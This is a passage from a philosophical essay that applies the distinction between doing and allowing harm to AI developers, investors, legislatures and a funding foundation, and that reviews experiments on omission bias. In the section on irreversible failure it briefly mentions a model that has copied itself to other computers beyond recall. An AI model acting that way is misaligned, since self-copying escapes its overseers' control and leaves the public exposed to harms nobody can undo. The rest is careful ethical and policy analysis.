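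AI developers could produce the same result. If every company tests its models for dangerous behaviour before release, a company that skips the tests omits something people take for granted, and the omission can count as doing harm. If all the companies stop testing, the same omission becomes normal and might count only as allowing harm. Companies should not be able to make their conduct less serious by all behaving badly. Woollard's test therefore works better here if "normal" means what people are entitled to expect, whatever companies usually do.

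It is partly an open question who decides what they are entitled to expect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woollard argued in a 2023 article on driverless cars that how the distinction applies to the designers and users of machines depends partly on norms and conventions that people have yet to establish. If she is right, a legislature that postpones setting safety standards also leaves it unclear whether a developer that omits a safeguard does harm or allows it. Developers, who have an interest in the answer, may then settle the question themselves through the standards they adopt.

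### Removing a barrier

Foot disagrees most sharply with Quinn and Bennett about people who remove a barrier to harm. Foot counts this as enabling, and so as a way of allowing harm. Quinn and Bennett count it as doing harm, because the harm happens through something the agent does. "I only removed a barrier" is a weaker defence than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Jonathan Schaffer's observation that in many guns the trigger works by releasing something that held back the firing mechanism.

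Jeff McMahan thinks neither side can be right about every case. Suppose someone jumps from a burning building and a firefighter sets up a net below. If the jumper's enemy takes the net away, the enemy kills him, but if the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, she only lets him die. On McMahan's rule, removing a barrier counts as allowing harm if the remover provided the barrier and it either needs more effort from her or has not yet begun to work. Otherwise, it counts as doing harm.

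Samuel Rickless defends the view that all such removals are allowings, and suggests that the enemy's malice distorts people's judgement. But *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* describes a pair of cases without malice. A private citizen takes a net from under a falling man to save his own wife from another burning building. The citizen seems to let the man die if the net is the citizen's, but to kill him if it is the falling man's, although the motive is the same in both cases. The example supports Woollard's view that the absence of a barrier can become part of the harmful sequence when the barrier belonged to the victim, or when the victim had a claim to it based on more than need.

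Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat enabling harm as a third category, alongside doing and allowing it. They think that people must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and still more to avoid doing it. Barry and two colleagues ran studies suggesting that ordinary people also see enabling as distinct from doing and allowing. These studies are some evidence of how people will react to the repeal of a safety rule, though they cannot show that those people are right.

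A government that repeals its own AI rules is removing a barrier it provided, so on McMahan's view, whether it does or allows the resulting harm depends on how the rules worked. If they needed continuing effort, such as inspectors and an annual budget, ending them is allowing harm. If companies obeyed them without supervision, the rules were like a finished net that stays up by itself, and repealing them is closer to doing harm. Cancelling rules that had not yet taken effect is allowing harm, because they were not yet working. That would cover the EU's amendments to parts of its AI Act that had not yet come into force. Woollard's view raises the separate issue of whose rules they were. A government may be entitled to withdraw safety rules it makes with its own discretion and resources, but if it holds them on behalf of the public, it looks more like the man who takes somebody else's net.

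The foundation could also remove a barrier. If it cancels its own planned grant to the coalition, it resembles the donor who cancels a direct debit and seems only to allow what follows. If it persuades other funders to cancel theirs, it interferes with protection it did not provide, and on McMahan's rule it may be doing harm.

### The tests applied to six actors

The table applies the four tests to the death in the hospital, on the assumption that nobody deliberately misused the model. The classifications are extrapolated from the tests, and the philosophers who devised the tests might not accept every classification.

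| Actor | Foot | Quinn | Bennett | Woollard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that keeps training while it studies safety | Initiates: doing | Action: doing | Doing when it starts a run; allowing if it leaves an automatic run going | Part of the sequence: doing |
| Investor that pays for the training run | Sustains, if the run would have stopped without the money: doing | Action: doing | Doing, or allowing if others would have paid | Part of the sequence, through the chips the money bought: doing |
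| Safety researcher at a laboratory who puts off reporting a fault | Forbears to prevent: allowing | Inaction: allowing | Allowing | Allowing, or doing if people are entitled to expect a report |
| Legislature that never regulated | Forbears to prevent: allowing | Inaction: allowing | Allowing | Allowing |
| Government that removes existing rules | Enables: allowing | Action: doing | Doing | Doing if the public had a claim to the rules; otherwise allowing |
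| Independent strategist who keeps studying | Forbears to prevent, at most: allowing | Inaction: allowing | Allowing | A condition at most: allowing |

By every test, the legislature and the strategist allowed the harm. No actor counts as doing the harm by every test, but the developer comes closest. It may sincerely say that it is waiting to learn more before it decides on safeguards, but it has postponed only the safeguards and is continuing development. The exception is a run that continues automatically, which counts as allowing harm under Bennett's test but as doing harm if it is treated like Quinn's example of the train. Quinn's answer seems better, because the developer wants the run to finish.

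The investor is harder to classify, because another agent's decision comes between the money and the death. *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, a paper on the responsibilities of governments, describes how morality and law usually treat such cases. Suppose I accidentally trip a stranger at an airport, she misses her flight, and someone murders her while she waits for the next one. I contributed to her death, but responsibility falls on the murderer, who chose to kill her. The paper holds that other people share responsibility only if they were involved in certain ways, such as encouraging the wrong or deliberately supplying the means for it. The investor did not want anyone to die, but it did want the training run that led to the death, so it is much closer to the developer than I am to the murderer. If a criminal had used the model to attack the hospital, the investor and the developer would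 both have a better defence, because they could point to someone else's choice.

The legislature can plausibly be said to have allowed the harm without doing it. The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argue that governments cannot rely on this distinction. A government always chooses between packages of policies, they say, and if it knowingly picks the one that leads to more deaths, it is as causally involved in those deaths as it would be in an execution. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* replies that fewer people might have died if the state had acted differently, yet the state may not have killed anyone. The same is true of a rescuer who lets five people drown because she could reach them only by driving over a sixth. The paper adds that failing to prohibit something does not by itself authorise it. On this view, a legislature that never passed a licensing law has not approved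 every model that such a law would have stopped.

That defence is weaker if the legislature also prevents others from acting. If I tie a man's hands so that he cannot parry an attacker's baseball bat, I am complicit when the attacker breaks his legs. Governments do something similar when they forbid people to enforce their own rights. The paper argues that this is usually fair, because a public system of enforcement makes each citizen safer. A national government could less easily use that justification if it barred its states from regulating frontier models and passed no law of its own, because it would have stopped them from protecting people without providing that protection itself. The row for the legislature assumes that it has left others free to act.

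How the safety researcher is classified depends heavily on her job. An employee in another department who notices a fault and says nothing probably allows the harm. If the company hired the researcher to find such faults and everyone relies on her reports, her silence resembles the actor's failure to appear. If she signs a test certificate that she knows to be wrong, she has acted, so the table's row no longer fits her.

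The strategist may not even have allowed the harm. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* describes it as odd to say that someone did or allowed a harm that would have unfolded in the same way whatever they did. Most strategists could say that their behavior made no such difference to most training runs. But a strategist who publishes a report urging legislators to wait, and whose readers drop their bill as a result, has acted to help keep a barrier from going up. The foundation belongs in the strategist's row while it only studies, provided its grant could have made some difference, and leaves that row once it asks others to wait as well.

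### Harm that began with one's own act

Often the actor helped to create the danger, a possibility the discussion so far has left out. In a case Jason Hanna discusses, a woman has put lethal poison in a teapot in the morning, and her intended victim always drinks from it in the afternoon. She can still warn him. If she says nothing, her silence looks like an omission, but it completes a killing she began. In a more immediate example from Ingmar Persson, a woman feels a spasm beginning in her finger and knows that her finger will pull the trigger of a gun unless she suppresses the spasm.

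Hanna argues that allowing oneself to have done harm, by failing to prevent the harm from one's own earlier act, lies somewhere between doing and allowing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his reasons. Suppose a woman has poisoned someone's drink and can either warn her victim or save five strangers from drowning. If failing to warn the victim were an ordinary allowing, she should save the five, but intuitively she must warn the victim. Now suppose that five people are about to drink her poison, and she can reach them in time only by driving over an unconscious man in the road. If failing to warn them were the same as killing them, she would face a choice between killing one and killing five, and should drive over him, but intuitively she may not.

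Persson doubts that anyone can justify this middle position. If it depends on what a person does now, he sees no reason why the present should be so special. If it depends on the harm being her own, she seems self-indulgent in caring more about avoiding doing harm herself than about the people at risk. These are serious objections to the theory, but the intuition about the teapot remains.

Charlotte Unruh points out that such cases are common in decisions that affect future generations, as when people decide whether to limit climate change that their own past emissions are causing. They are probably common in AI too. Suppose a company published a model last year, for anyone to copy, and now discovers a fault that could shut down hospital computers. It cannot recall the copies, but it can warn hospitals and offer them a repair. If it postpones the warning while it studies the fault, it is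 in a worse moral position than an outside researcher who discovers the same fault and also waits. Hanna's cases suggest that the company should put the people its own model endangers ahead of a somewhat larger number whom it could help in other ways. They also suggest that it would be wrong for the company to seriously harm innocent strangers to destroy the copies on their machines.

To classify a postponement, an actor should therefore also consider what it did before it decided to wait. If the foundation had helped start the company that trained the hospital model, "we were only studying the question" would be a much less complete description of its role.

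### "Someone else would build it anyway"

Developers cannot generally excuse building a dangerous model by saying, as they often do, that a competitor would otherwise build it. The case of Franz, the SS torturer whose colleague Hans would have taken his place, has already shown this. Frances Howard-Snyder devised the case to attack another claim, that a person merely allows a harm if it would have happened in her absence. On that test, Franz merely allowed his victim's death, which is absurd. Someone might defend the test by saying that Hans would have caused a different death, but Howard-Snyder answers, in a note to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that this assumes the point at issue.

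Another of her cases is closer to a race between companies. An assassin named Sassan is about to shoot Victor, while a second assassin, Baxter, watches from across the street and will shoot if Sassan hesitates. Sassan knows this, and knows he could turn his gun on Baxter, but he is set on killing Victor and fires. On Bennett's test, Sassan seems to have let Victor die, because Victor would also have died if Sassan had done almost anything else. Yet Howard-Snyder writes in the 2002 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, "A clearer case of killing is impossible to find." Bennett suggested that Victor would at least have died a little later if Sassan had held back. Howard-Snyder replied by changing the story so that Baxter's bullet would have killed Victor at exactly the same moment.

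*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* traces the problem to the mistaken assumption that people do or allow a harm only if their behaviour makes the difference to whether it happens. Sassan would still have harmed Victor by shooting him even if he had no way of stopping Baxter. According to Woollard, Foot's test gets this right once we ask which sequence actually killed Victor, because Sassan initiated the one that did, out of the two that might have. Quinn's test gives the same answer, because Sassan's most direct contribution was an action, pulling the trigger. If he had sat down to make a daisy chain and left the shooting to Baxter, his most direct contribution would have been an inaction.

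Woollard's later account, on which at least one link in the chain must depend on what the agent did, still faces a puzzle. Blair imagines a device that would have fired the gun at the same moment if the killer had not, so the bullet would have left the barrel anyway. Woollard suggested to him that a sufficiently detailed description will always include some link that does depend on the killer, such as the pressure on the trigger. Blair thinks someone could always describe an equally detailed backup. Whoever is right, the problem hardly arises between AI companies, because no competitor is ready to reproduce a laboratory's work step by step at the same moment.

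A developer that trains a dangerous model because its rival would otherwise do so is therefore in Sassan's position, and it does the harm that its model causes. Its excuse is in one respect weaker than his, because Baxter would have killed Victor just as surely and just as soon, whereas a rival company would probably finish later, with a different model and different safeguards. The developer may still argue that going ahead is justified, for example because the world is safer if a careful company wins, but that argument has to meet whatever standard applies to actions. Sassan also had a third option besides shooting Victor or leaving him to Baxter. A developer has a more peaceful third option, which is to support rules that bind its rival as well.

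The excuse is stronger for people who only postpone, but it covers fewer cases than they may think. The foundation is excused if nothing it could have done would have interrupted the sequence that killed the patient, for example because the legislature would have rejected the bill. An actor is not excused just because another disaster would have happened instead. A legislature that could have stopped the training run in its own country allowed the harm that model caused, even if a foreign company would have built an equally dangerous one.

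## Deciding how much the difference between doing and allowing should count

If the foundation only studied licensing while the dangerous model was being developed, it at most allowed the patient's death, and the company that trained the model probably did the harm. The foundation's staff may conclude that they need much less of a defence than the company does. They are right only if the difference between doing and allowing matters in itself. The difference might matter only because doing harm usually involves something else, such as a worse motive or a harm that was easier to avoid.

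### Rachels and Bennett against the distinction

In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, the philosopher James Rachels (1975) described two cases meant to be exactly alike, except that one is a killing and the other a letting die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his cousin too, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Most people think Jones is just as bad as Smith. Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, and that when a typical killing is worse than a typical letting die, something else makes it worse.

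A similar pair in AI might involve two engineers who both want a hospital's computers to fail. One plants a fault in a model the hospital uses, and the other happens to find the same fault and keeps quiet. The second engineer seems hardly better than the first. But very few people who postpone decisions about AI hope for a disaster, so it isn't obvious how much they can learn from comparing two people who do.

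Jonathan Bennett reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. He thinks the number of alternatives counted in his test has no moral importance in itself, but usually indicates how hard the harm was to avoid, which does matter. If a killing and a letting die are equally hard to avoid and nothing else differs, he thinks neither is worse.

It is often easy to avoid doing harm. Not pushing someone into a river, for example, usually takes no effort. But preventing harm can be just as easy, as when someone only has to throw a life preserver, and avoiding doing harm can be hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a driver whose brakes have failed and who must hold tight to a tree to stop his car from running into a pedestrian. On Bennett's view, the foundation therefore deserves little leniency for merely allowing what follows from the delay, because it could avoid the delay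 by paying for both the study and the campaign, which it can afford. A legislature has a better excuse, because it would have to draft a bill, hold hearings and find a majority.

Bennett also answers a board that says the patient would have died even if the foundation had never existed. In that case there would have been no conduct to judge. But the foundation does exist and could have helped to prevent the death, so people can judge what it did instead. Bennett thinks only muddled thinking could make "I could have prevented it, but I did not" look like "I had nothing to do with it".

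### What one pair of cases can show

Shelly Kagan is a critic of the distinction, but he thinks the argument from the two cousins fails. The argument requires that if a factor matters at all, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike. Kagan replies that this assumes the moral status of an act is a sum, to which each factor contributes a separate amount. He asks why the factors should be added and not, for example, multiplied. He also points out that someone might describe another pair, matched just as well, in which the killing seems far worse. The same reasoning would then prove both that killing is worse than letting die and that it is not.

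Multiplication could explain the bathtub case. Suppose, as an invented rule, that allowing a harm rather than doing it doubles the weight of any excuse a person has. Jones has no excuse to double, so he is judged no better than Smith. But a mother who lets a stranger drown because she is holding up her own child is judged much better than one who drowns a stranger for her child's sake. Most people who postpone decisions about AI have at least some excuse, so they are more like the mother who lets the stranger drown than like Jones.

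Other philosophers doubt that the bathtub cases are properly matched, or that they are morally equal. Scott Hill notes that Jones could have either killed the boy or let him die, while Smith could not have merely let him die. Hill thinks a man who finds his cousin drowning and chooses to kill him anyway does something worse than either Smith or Jones did. Frances Kamm thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if doing so would bring the boy back to life. Readers who don't share that reaction will find her argument weak, but it at least shows that calling the two cases "equally bad" can hide differences in what each man may be made to sacrifice.

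Kamm has a simpler case without villains. In the usual trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a track where it will kill one person. Many people think she may turn it, and Derek Parfit used such cases to argue that it doesn't matter which group a threat is already heading towards. Kamm puts five people on each track. If doing harm were no harder to justify than allowing it, the bystander could toss a coin, but she clearly must leave the trolley alone. Kamm concludes that if the bystander may turn the trolley towards one person, she may do so despite the difference between doing and allowing harm.

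This seems to be good evidence that the distinction has some weight, but it doesn't show how much. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who introduced the bystander case, later decided that the bystander may not turn the trolley even to save five, since few of us would turn it onto ourselves. Lee (2011), in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, discusses a surgeon who could save five patients by killing one person for his organs. Almost everyone thinks the surgeon must not, although the numbers are the same as in the trolley case. So we shouldn't expect a fixed ratio for weighing harms done against harms allowed, in AI policy or anywhere else.

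### Rights over one's own body

A defender of the distinction also needs to explain why it matters. Philippa Foot argues that it matters because rights against interference are stronger than rights to help. But Liu (2012) says in *A Robust Defence of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* that Foot supports this mainly with intuitions about cases. Alastair Norcross suspects that we have such intuitions, for example that a right not to be poisoned is stronger than a right to be fed, only because we already think that killing is worse than letting die.

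Warren Quinn tries to justify giving priority to rights against being harmed. If others were allowed to kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose, his refusal would never make a difference. Quinn thinks that his body would then belong to the community. For it to be his, his say over it must be able to override the greater needs of others. Frances Howard-Snyder objects that this is a reason to give some rights priority, but not a reason to choose rights against being harmed. One could also give priority to the rights of children over those of adults, or to rights over the upper half of the body.

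Fiona Woollard fills part of the gap by arguing that our bodies and belongings are really ours only if others may not damage them and we are not constantly obliged to use them to help others. The first condition gives us a constraint against doing harm, and the second gives us a permission to allow it. This is a better explanation than Quinn's, but it is awkward for institutions because the permission is strongest when a private person decides how to use her own time and savings. It seems weaker for a foundation, whose donors gave their money for a purpose, and weaker still for a legislature, which holds its powers on behalf of other people.

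Liu defends a more cautious version by listing what goes wrong in each case. When someone lets a person die, a life is lost, and so is that person's authority over it. Killing adds a third evil, an unjust interference with the victim. Liu concludes that killing one innocent person is harder to justify than letting one die, but leaves open whether it is harder to justify than letting five die. Since he treats the third evil as added weight, he may be relying on something close to the addition that Kagan questioned. But even if his list is right, "we only allowed it" should not end the discussion, because two of the three evils are still present when someone is allowed to die.

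### A lower standard of justification

Another of Quinn's points matters a great deal for postponement. He thinks the distinction between doing and allowing affects how much it takes to justify conduct, not how bad the conduct is when nothing justifies it. His example is the right to keep people out of one's home. The police can override it more easily than an ordinary citizen can, because they may have a good reason to come in. But when the police break in without a good reason, that is at least as bad as a break-in by a neighbour. Quinn writes that blame depends much more on motive and expected harm than on how easily the right can be overridden. On this reading, Jones can be as bad as Smith even if the distinction holds, because neither had a justification.

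Suppose the foundation expects that delaying the campaign will result in 10 deaths, and that the study will save 12 lives by leading to a better law. If delaying only allows the deaths, saving 12 lives may be enough to justify it. If delaying counts as doing harm, the study might have to save 50 or 100. If the study would save only 3, the delay is unjustified on either standard, unless the foundation has another good reason. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that allowing harm still needs justification, even if it needs less than doing harm.

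The demand for a justification can be easy to meet. A foundation that turns the coalition down to pay for malaria nets has justified itself, because it put the money to another good use. A foundation that postpones is less able to give that answer, since its money may sit in a bank for the year. "We have not decided yet" describes the foundation's position without giving a reason for it. If the board postponed to avoid an argument with a donor, Quinn's point about the police suggests that the postponement could be as bad as an unjustified action with the same expected harm.

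### Whether governments can rely on the distinction

In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005), Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued that a government is always choosing between packages of policies. They started from research suggesting that each execution prevents about 18 murders. They did not vouch for this research, which other scholars heavily criticized. But they argued that if it was right, a state that refused to execute murderers was choosing more deaths over fewer, and could not defend itself by calling the refusal an omission.

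The part of Sunstein and Vermeule's argument most relevant to AI is their account of why the distinction might be sound for individuals. People who harm others usually show worse character than people who fail to help. A general duty to help would take away much of our freedom. Assessing everything that each person has left undone would also be overwhelming, especially as someone who fails to help one person is often helping another. Sunstein and Vermeule argue that these reasons lose their force when applied to public officials. An official can't complain that her liberty suffers when citizens ask her to act against domestic violence. They imagine a monarch who writes the whole law of homicide and then, when her subjects kill one another, claims a private person's freedom not to get involved.

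They also argue that when a court rejects a homeowner's claim against a polluting factory, it gives the factory a right to pollute. By the same reasoning, a legislature without a licensing law has given developers a right to train without a licence. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* denies this step, but the legislature gains little even if the paper is right, because it still knew it could choose different rules, and citizens can still ask why it preferred the present ones.

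Steiker replied in the same issue of the *Stanford Law Review* with *No, capital punishment is not morally required*. She does not dispute that government is a distinctive kind of moral agent, but she objects to extending this idea from civil regulation to criminal justice. An execution is a purposeful killing, whereas a state that fails to deter a murder has at worst been reckless or knowingly let it happen. Punishment can also be unjust in ways that do not depend on the number of deaths. These are serious objections to an argument for executions, but they do not help a legislature justify postponing a licensing law, because licensing is ordinary regulation, where Steiker finds the idea least troubling.

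Lee is more critical. He agrees that the difference between acts and omissions is of little help in judging governments, but points out that opponents of the death penalty usually rely on the difference between doing and allowing, which the argument doesn't undermine. He also thinks the argument proves too much. In 1995 Congress repealed the federal speed limits, and one study attributed 12,545 road deaths over the next ten years to the repeal. Lee writes that if the government killed those people, there would be a strong case that an absurdly low speed limit is morally obligatory.

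Sunstein and Vermeule have a partial answer, which is that rejecting the distinction "only begins the analysis". Building a large road predictably kills some of the workers, and it may still be right if the benefits are great enough. They could say the same about faster driving. But then, as Lee suspects, they are simply weighing total consequences, which they had claimed their argument did not require. The fair conclusion seems to be that a legislature can truthfully say it allowed a harm and did not do it, but cannot use this as a reason for not comparing its policies. The comparison might still favour waiting, for example if a badly written licence would delay useful medical models and do little for safety.

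### Duties that come with a role

Lee defends the distinction but thinks it is weak protection for governments, because it matters most between strangers and loses force between a protector and the people she protects. He illustrates this by adapting the novel *Sophie's Choice*. A prison guard tells Sophie that he will free five children if she shoots a prisoner called Bruno. If the children are strangers to her, perhaps she must refuse. If they are her own, and Bruno has murdered her husband, it is much less clear that she can justify refusing by saying she would only be allowing their deaths.

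A protector's role makes it harder to justify allowing harm to the people in their care, but it doesn't remove the rights of everyone else. Lee holds, for example, that a father may not kill a stranger for organs, even if all five of his children need them. So a regulator that owes the public protection from dangerous models must still stay within its legal powers, and a safety team may not sabotage a rival's computers.

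A role can also require delay. A regulator may have a duty to hear from the companies it would restrict and to check the evidence against them, and rushing would breach that duty. But the same role limits how long it can take. A regulator responsible for assessing frontier models can't call itself a bystander if it leaves a warning unread for six months. It has a better defence if the legislature gave it two inspectors for the whole country, though the legislature then has more to explain. A safety team has a similar role inside a company, so its silence needs a stronger justification than other employees' silence does.

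The foundation's duties are looser. Even if its charter commits it to reducing the danger from AI, it is normally free to choose between projects, and nobody has appointed it to protect hospital patients. It would owe the coalition more if it had persuaded the coalition to turn down other donors. Sunstein and Vermeule note that an omission can count as an action when the person had a duty to act, especially if that person created the conditions that threaten harm.

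### When failure cannot be undone

William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's alignment teams for three years, argues on other grounds for treating action and inaction differently. His *Principles for the AGI Race* concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things a human can. He wants to prevent two kinds of error, taking decisions that risk a disaster and racing unnecessarily to build a dangerous technology. In both cases, he writes, "I fear more the costs of action, rather than the costs of inaction", and he thinks this is the right attitude when nobody can recover from failure.

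He concludes from this that anyone who would impose serious risks on others needs overwhelming evidence of a net benefit, and that independent reviewers should check that evidence. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough, because the calculation could easily be wrong, but he thinks ten times as large might be. Discussing the first atomic test, he says a one in 1,000 chance of destroying the world was probably too high. He also asks anyone who claims to be in a race to find out whether competitors really are close behind, to plan how to stop, and to try seriously to negotiate.

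Saunders is worried about people who release a dangerous system, and he wants a government that can check them. His argument may therefore offer less support to a regulator that waits than it first seems to. In the same essay he backs SB 1047, a Californian bill on frontier AI, and criticises Anthropic for getting a proposed Frontier Model Division removed from it. Anthropic had objected that the division's mandate was vague and that it might harm start-ups. Saunders grants that the division could have worked badly, but says it would only have advised the state's attorney general and could not have imposed fines. He thinks Anthropic could at least have asked for lower penalties for breaches that had not yet caused harm, so that misguided enforcement would be only an annoyance.

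Saunders's reason for caution therefore depends on whether people can undo the result, and it doesn't favour inaction in general. A developer cannot recall a model that has copied itself to other computers, but a legislature can usually amend a bad licensing rule, if slowly. On this argument, the developer has reason to hold back and the regulator has little reason to wait. The regulator would have more reason to wait if the rule itself might cause a permanent loss, for example by giving one company lasting control of the technology or by driving training to a country with no safeguards. A legislator who uses Saunders's argument to justify waiting should have to show that some danger of this kind is realistic.

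A developer may reply that stopping is irreversible too, because a reckless rival could take the lead permanently. Saunders doesn't rule this out, but his conditions for racing require the developer to show it. That seems right, since the developer would be imposing the risk on people who never agreed to it.

### Equal scrutiny and equal blame

The views differ on what the three actors should do. In the table, each actor has so far done what it did in the hospital case.

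| View | Foundation that studies first | Legislature that postpones licensing | Developer that keeps training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The distinction has no weight of its own | Justify the delay by the same standard as an action, counting how easy it was to avoid | The same, though passing a law is harder than making a grant | The same, counting what it would cost to stop |
| Doing harm takes more to justify | Give a reason, which can be fairly modest | Give a stronger reason, because it has a duty to protect the public | Show a much larger benefit |
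| Governments cannot rely on inaction | No special demand on private bodies | Compare licensing with the present rules on their merits | No special demand on private bodies |
| Irreversible risks need overwhelming evidence | Fund now or wait, unless either choice risks a permanent loss | Act early if it can correct the rule later | Stop unless outside reviewers confirm a very large net benefit |

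Every row is compatible with equal scrutiny, which means asking someone who waits the same questions as someone who acts: what they expected to happen, what else they could have done, and why they chose as they did. Even people who think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it can accept this, because they need to hear the reasons for a postponement to tell whether it meets the lower standard.

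Equal blame is a much stronger claim, and it doesn't follow. Lee quotes Steiker's example of a mother who fails to protect her child from a boyfriend who murders the child. Because she has a duty to protect the child, she cannot defend herself by saying she merely failed to act. But how guilty she is depends on her state of mind. She is guilty of negligent homicide if she should have known of the danger, of manslaughter if she knowingly ignored it, and of first-degree murder only if she wanted the child to die.

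An inquiry into the hospital death should therefore ask for the foundation's board minutes as well as the developer's test results. It might find that the board had good reason to doubt the licensing campaign, while the developer had ignored a failed test, and it would then blame them very differently. But if the developer had passed every outside review and a regulator had left a warning about the fault unread, the regulator might deserve more blame for allowing the death than the developer does for causing it.

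## Testing a preference for waiting for omission bias

A board can sincerely say that it postponed a decision to learn more when its main reason was that waiting did not feel like doing anything. Psychologists have tested for this preference by giving people choices in which acting does no more harm than not acting, and often does less. Their experiments can show that people lean towards inaction, but not that people are wrong to do so, because anyone who thinks doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it has a reason for the preference.

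### Harsher judgements of action

In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) gave people stories in which someone causes harm either by acting or by keeping quiet. In one, John, a club tennis player, is about to play the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. John wants Lendl to fall ill, and he knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Lendl orders it unprompted and John says nothing. Ten of 33 subjects thought John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, and the other 23 saw no difference.

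Spranca and colleagues also asked subjects to decide whether to treat a disease. The disease would kill with a probability of 20 per cent, and the treatment would cure it but kill with a probability of 15 per cent. In 13 per cent of cases, subjects refused the treatment and explained that they did not want to be responsible for causing deaths. When the experimenters swapped the two probabilities, subjects chose the treatment, now the more dangerous option, in only 2 per cent of cases. It made no difference whether they imagined themselves as a patient, a doctor or a public health official.

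Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the tennis story with 313 Americans recruited online. They added a second story from the original experiment, in which a witness to a car accident protects a neighbour either by lying to the police or by staying silent. Each subject in 1991 had read all the endings and could compare them, but each participant in 2020 read only one ending of each story, so nobody could guess that the experiment was about the difference between acting and not acting. Participants still judged the harmful action more immoral, by just under half a standard deviation (0.45 to 0.47), and held the person who acted more responsible (0.40 to 0.53).

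They also thought that John intended the harm more when he recommended the dressing, although he had the same plan in both endings. That inference is often sound in ordinary life, because doing something usually takes more determination than leaving it undone. But it may mislead people who judge AI decisions. If a developer and a regulator both knew about a fault and both hoped it would cause no trouble, observers may suspect the developer of worse intentions just because the developer acted and the regulator didn't.

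*The omission strategy* argues that people choose omissions to protect themselves from blame, because of how others judge acts and omissions. Suppose a programme officer at the foundation expects the newspapers to criticise her if the licensing campaign backfires, but expects no one to notice if it starts a year late. She has a reason to wait, but it concerns her reputation, not whether licensing makes anyone safer. She could ask herself whether she would still wait if nobody could find out who made the decision.

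### A vaccine that kills fewer children than the disease

The best-known experiments on decisions are in *Reluctance to vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 1990). Ritov and Baron asked 53 undergraduates to imagine a disease that kills 10 children in every 10,000. A vaccine prevents it completely, but its side effects kill some children, who may not be the ones the disease would have killed. The students said how many deaths per 10,000 from side effects the government should tolerate in a compulsory programme. Any figure up to nine would save lives overall. Only 9 per cent answered nine or ten, 57 per cent answered between one and eight, and 23 per cent would tolerate no deaths.

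The experimenters then changed the vaccine so that it would kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway. With that change, 47 per cent accepted the maximum risk. Many students therefore seem to have objected to killing a child who would otherwise have lived, which is a recognisable moral concern rather than plain passivity. Ritov and Baron answer that a child picked at random is safer with the vaccine, so every child would prefer the government to act. Someone who thinks doing harm is morally different from allowing it can reject that argument, but a student who accepts it has no remaining reason to refuse the vaccine.

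A second experiment, with 28 students, is closely relevant to people who want to study a question before acting. Ritov and Baron told the students that 100 children in every 10,000 were susceptible to the vaccine's side effects, and that no test could show which ones. The overall risk stayed the same, so this information should have made no difference, yet 12 students became less willing to vaccinate and only two became more willing. When Ritov and Baron made the missing fact more vivid by attributing the deaths to a chemical in the child's body, the average number of deaths that students would tolerate when deciding for their own child fell to 3.2, from 5.5 in the basic case. Some students might have suspected that a determined parent could get a test, so Ritov and Baron told another 22 that doctors could do it only at birth and that it hadn't been invented when their child was born. These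 students showed the same reluctance.

Missing information about the disease had no such effect. In a third experiment, 18 of 30 students became less likely to vaccinate when they heard of a risk group for the vaccine, and three became more likely. When they heard of a risk group for the flu, eight became less likely and ten more likely, which is about what chance would produce. The students treated missing information as a reason for caution only when it concerned the effects of acting.

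The foundation's staff could easily do the same. They already have a list of things nobody knows about licensing, and they should write a second list for a future without licensing, including questions such as what an unlicensed model could do in 2029. Then they should cross out every question that 12 months of research cannot answer. A question that will still be unanswered next December may be a reason to think licensing is risky, but it is not a reason to postpone the campaign for a study.

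Ritov and Baron also found that students would tolerate about seven deaths in 10,000 if the vaccine failed to protect some children, but about five and a half if its side effects killed children. This difference could help the staff sort their objections. A legislator may similarly forgive a licensing law that fails to stop a dangerous model more readily than one that bankrupts a useful start-up. If the two harms are equally large and equally likely, she should at least notice that she is weighing them differently.

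Ritov and Baron write that most of their subjects showed no bias. This is hard to reconcile with their first experiment, in which four out of five students set their limit on vaccine deaths below the point where the vaccine would stop saving lives overall. In their last experiment, 40 students were told that a vaccine would kill 10 children in 100,000. On average, they would use it only if the disease killed more than 2,584 in 100,000. A few extreme answers can raise such an average, so it is a poor guide to the typical student's answer.

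### Preferring inaction or preferring the present

Most of these choices mix a preference for not acting with a preference for the status quo, because doing nothing also keeps everything as it is. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, separated the two by describing situations that would change unless somebody stepped in. Twenty students read about Frank, whose investment manager proposes to move his shares to another company. Frank does not object, and he loses out by $1,200. Henry receives a similar proposal, objects, keeps his old shares, and loses out by the same amount. If people dislike change, Frank should feel worse, and if they dislike having acted, Henry should. Across this and four similar stories, 14 of the students usually said the person in Henry's position would feel worse, and four usually said the opposite.

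A second experiment gave 50 students everyday choices, for example between student loans, library rules or insurance policies. The experimenters varied separately which option a student currently had and which one she would get by doing nothing. Sometimes a student changed her mind between two versions of a choice that differed only in what would follow from inaction. In those cases she favoured inaction 72 per cent of the time. When the two versions differed only in which option was the current one, she favoured the current option 51 per cent of the time, so the current state hardly mattered. Students changed their minds in about a quarter of the pairs and otherwise kept to the option they liked better.

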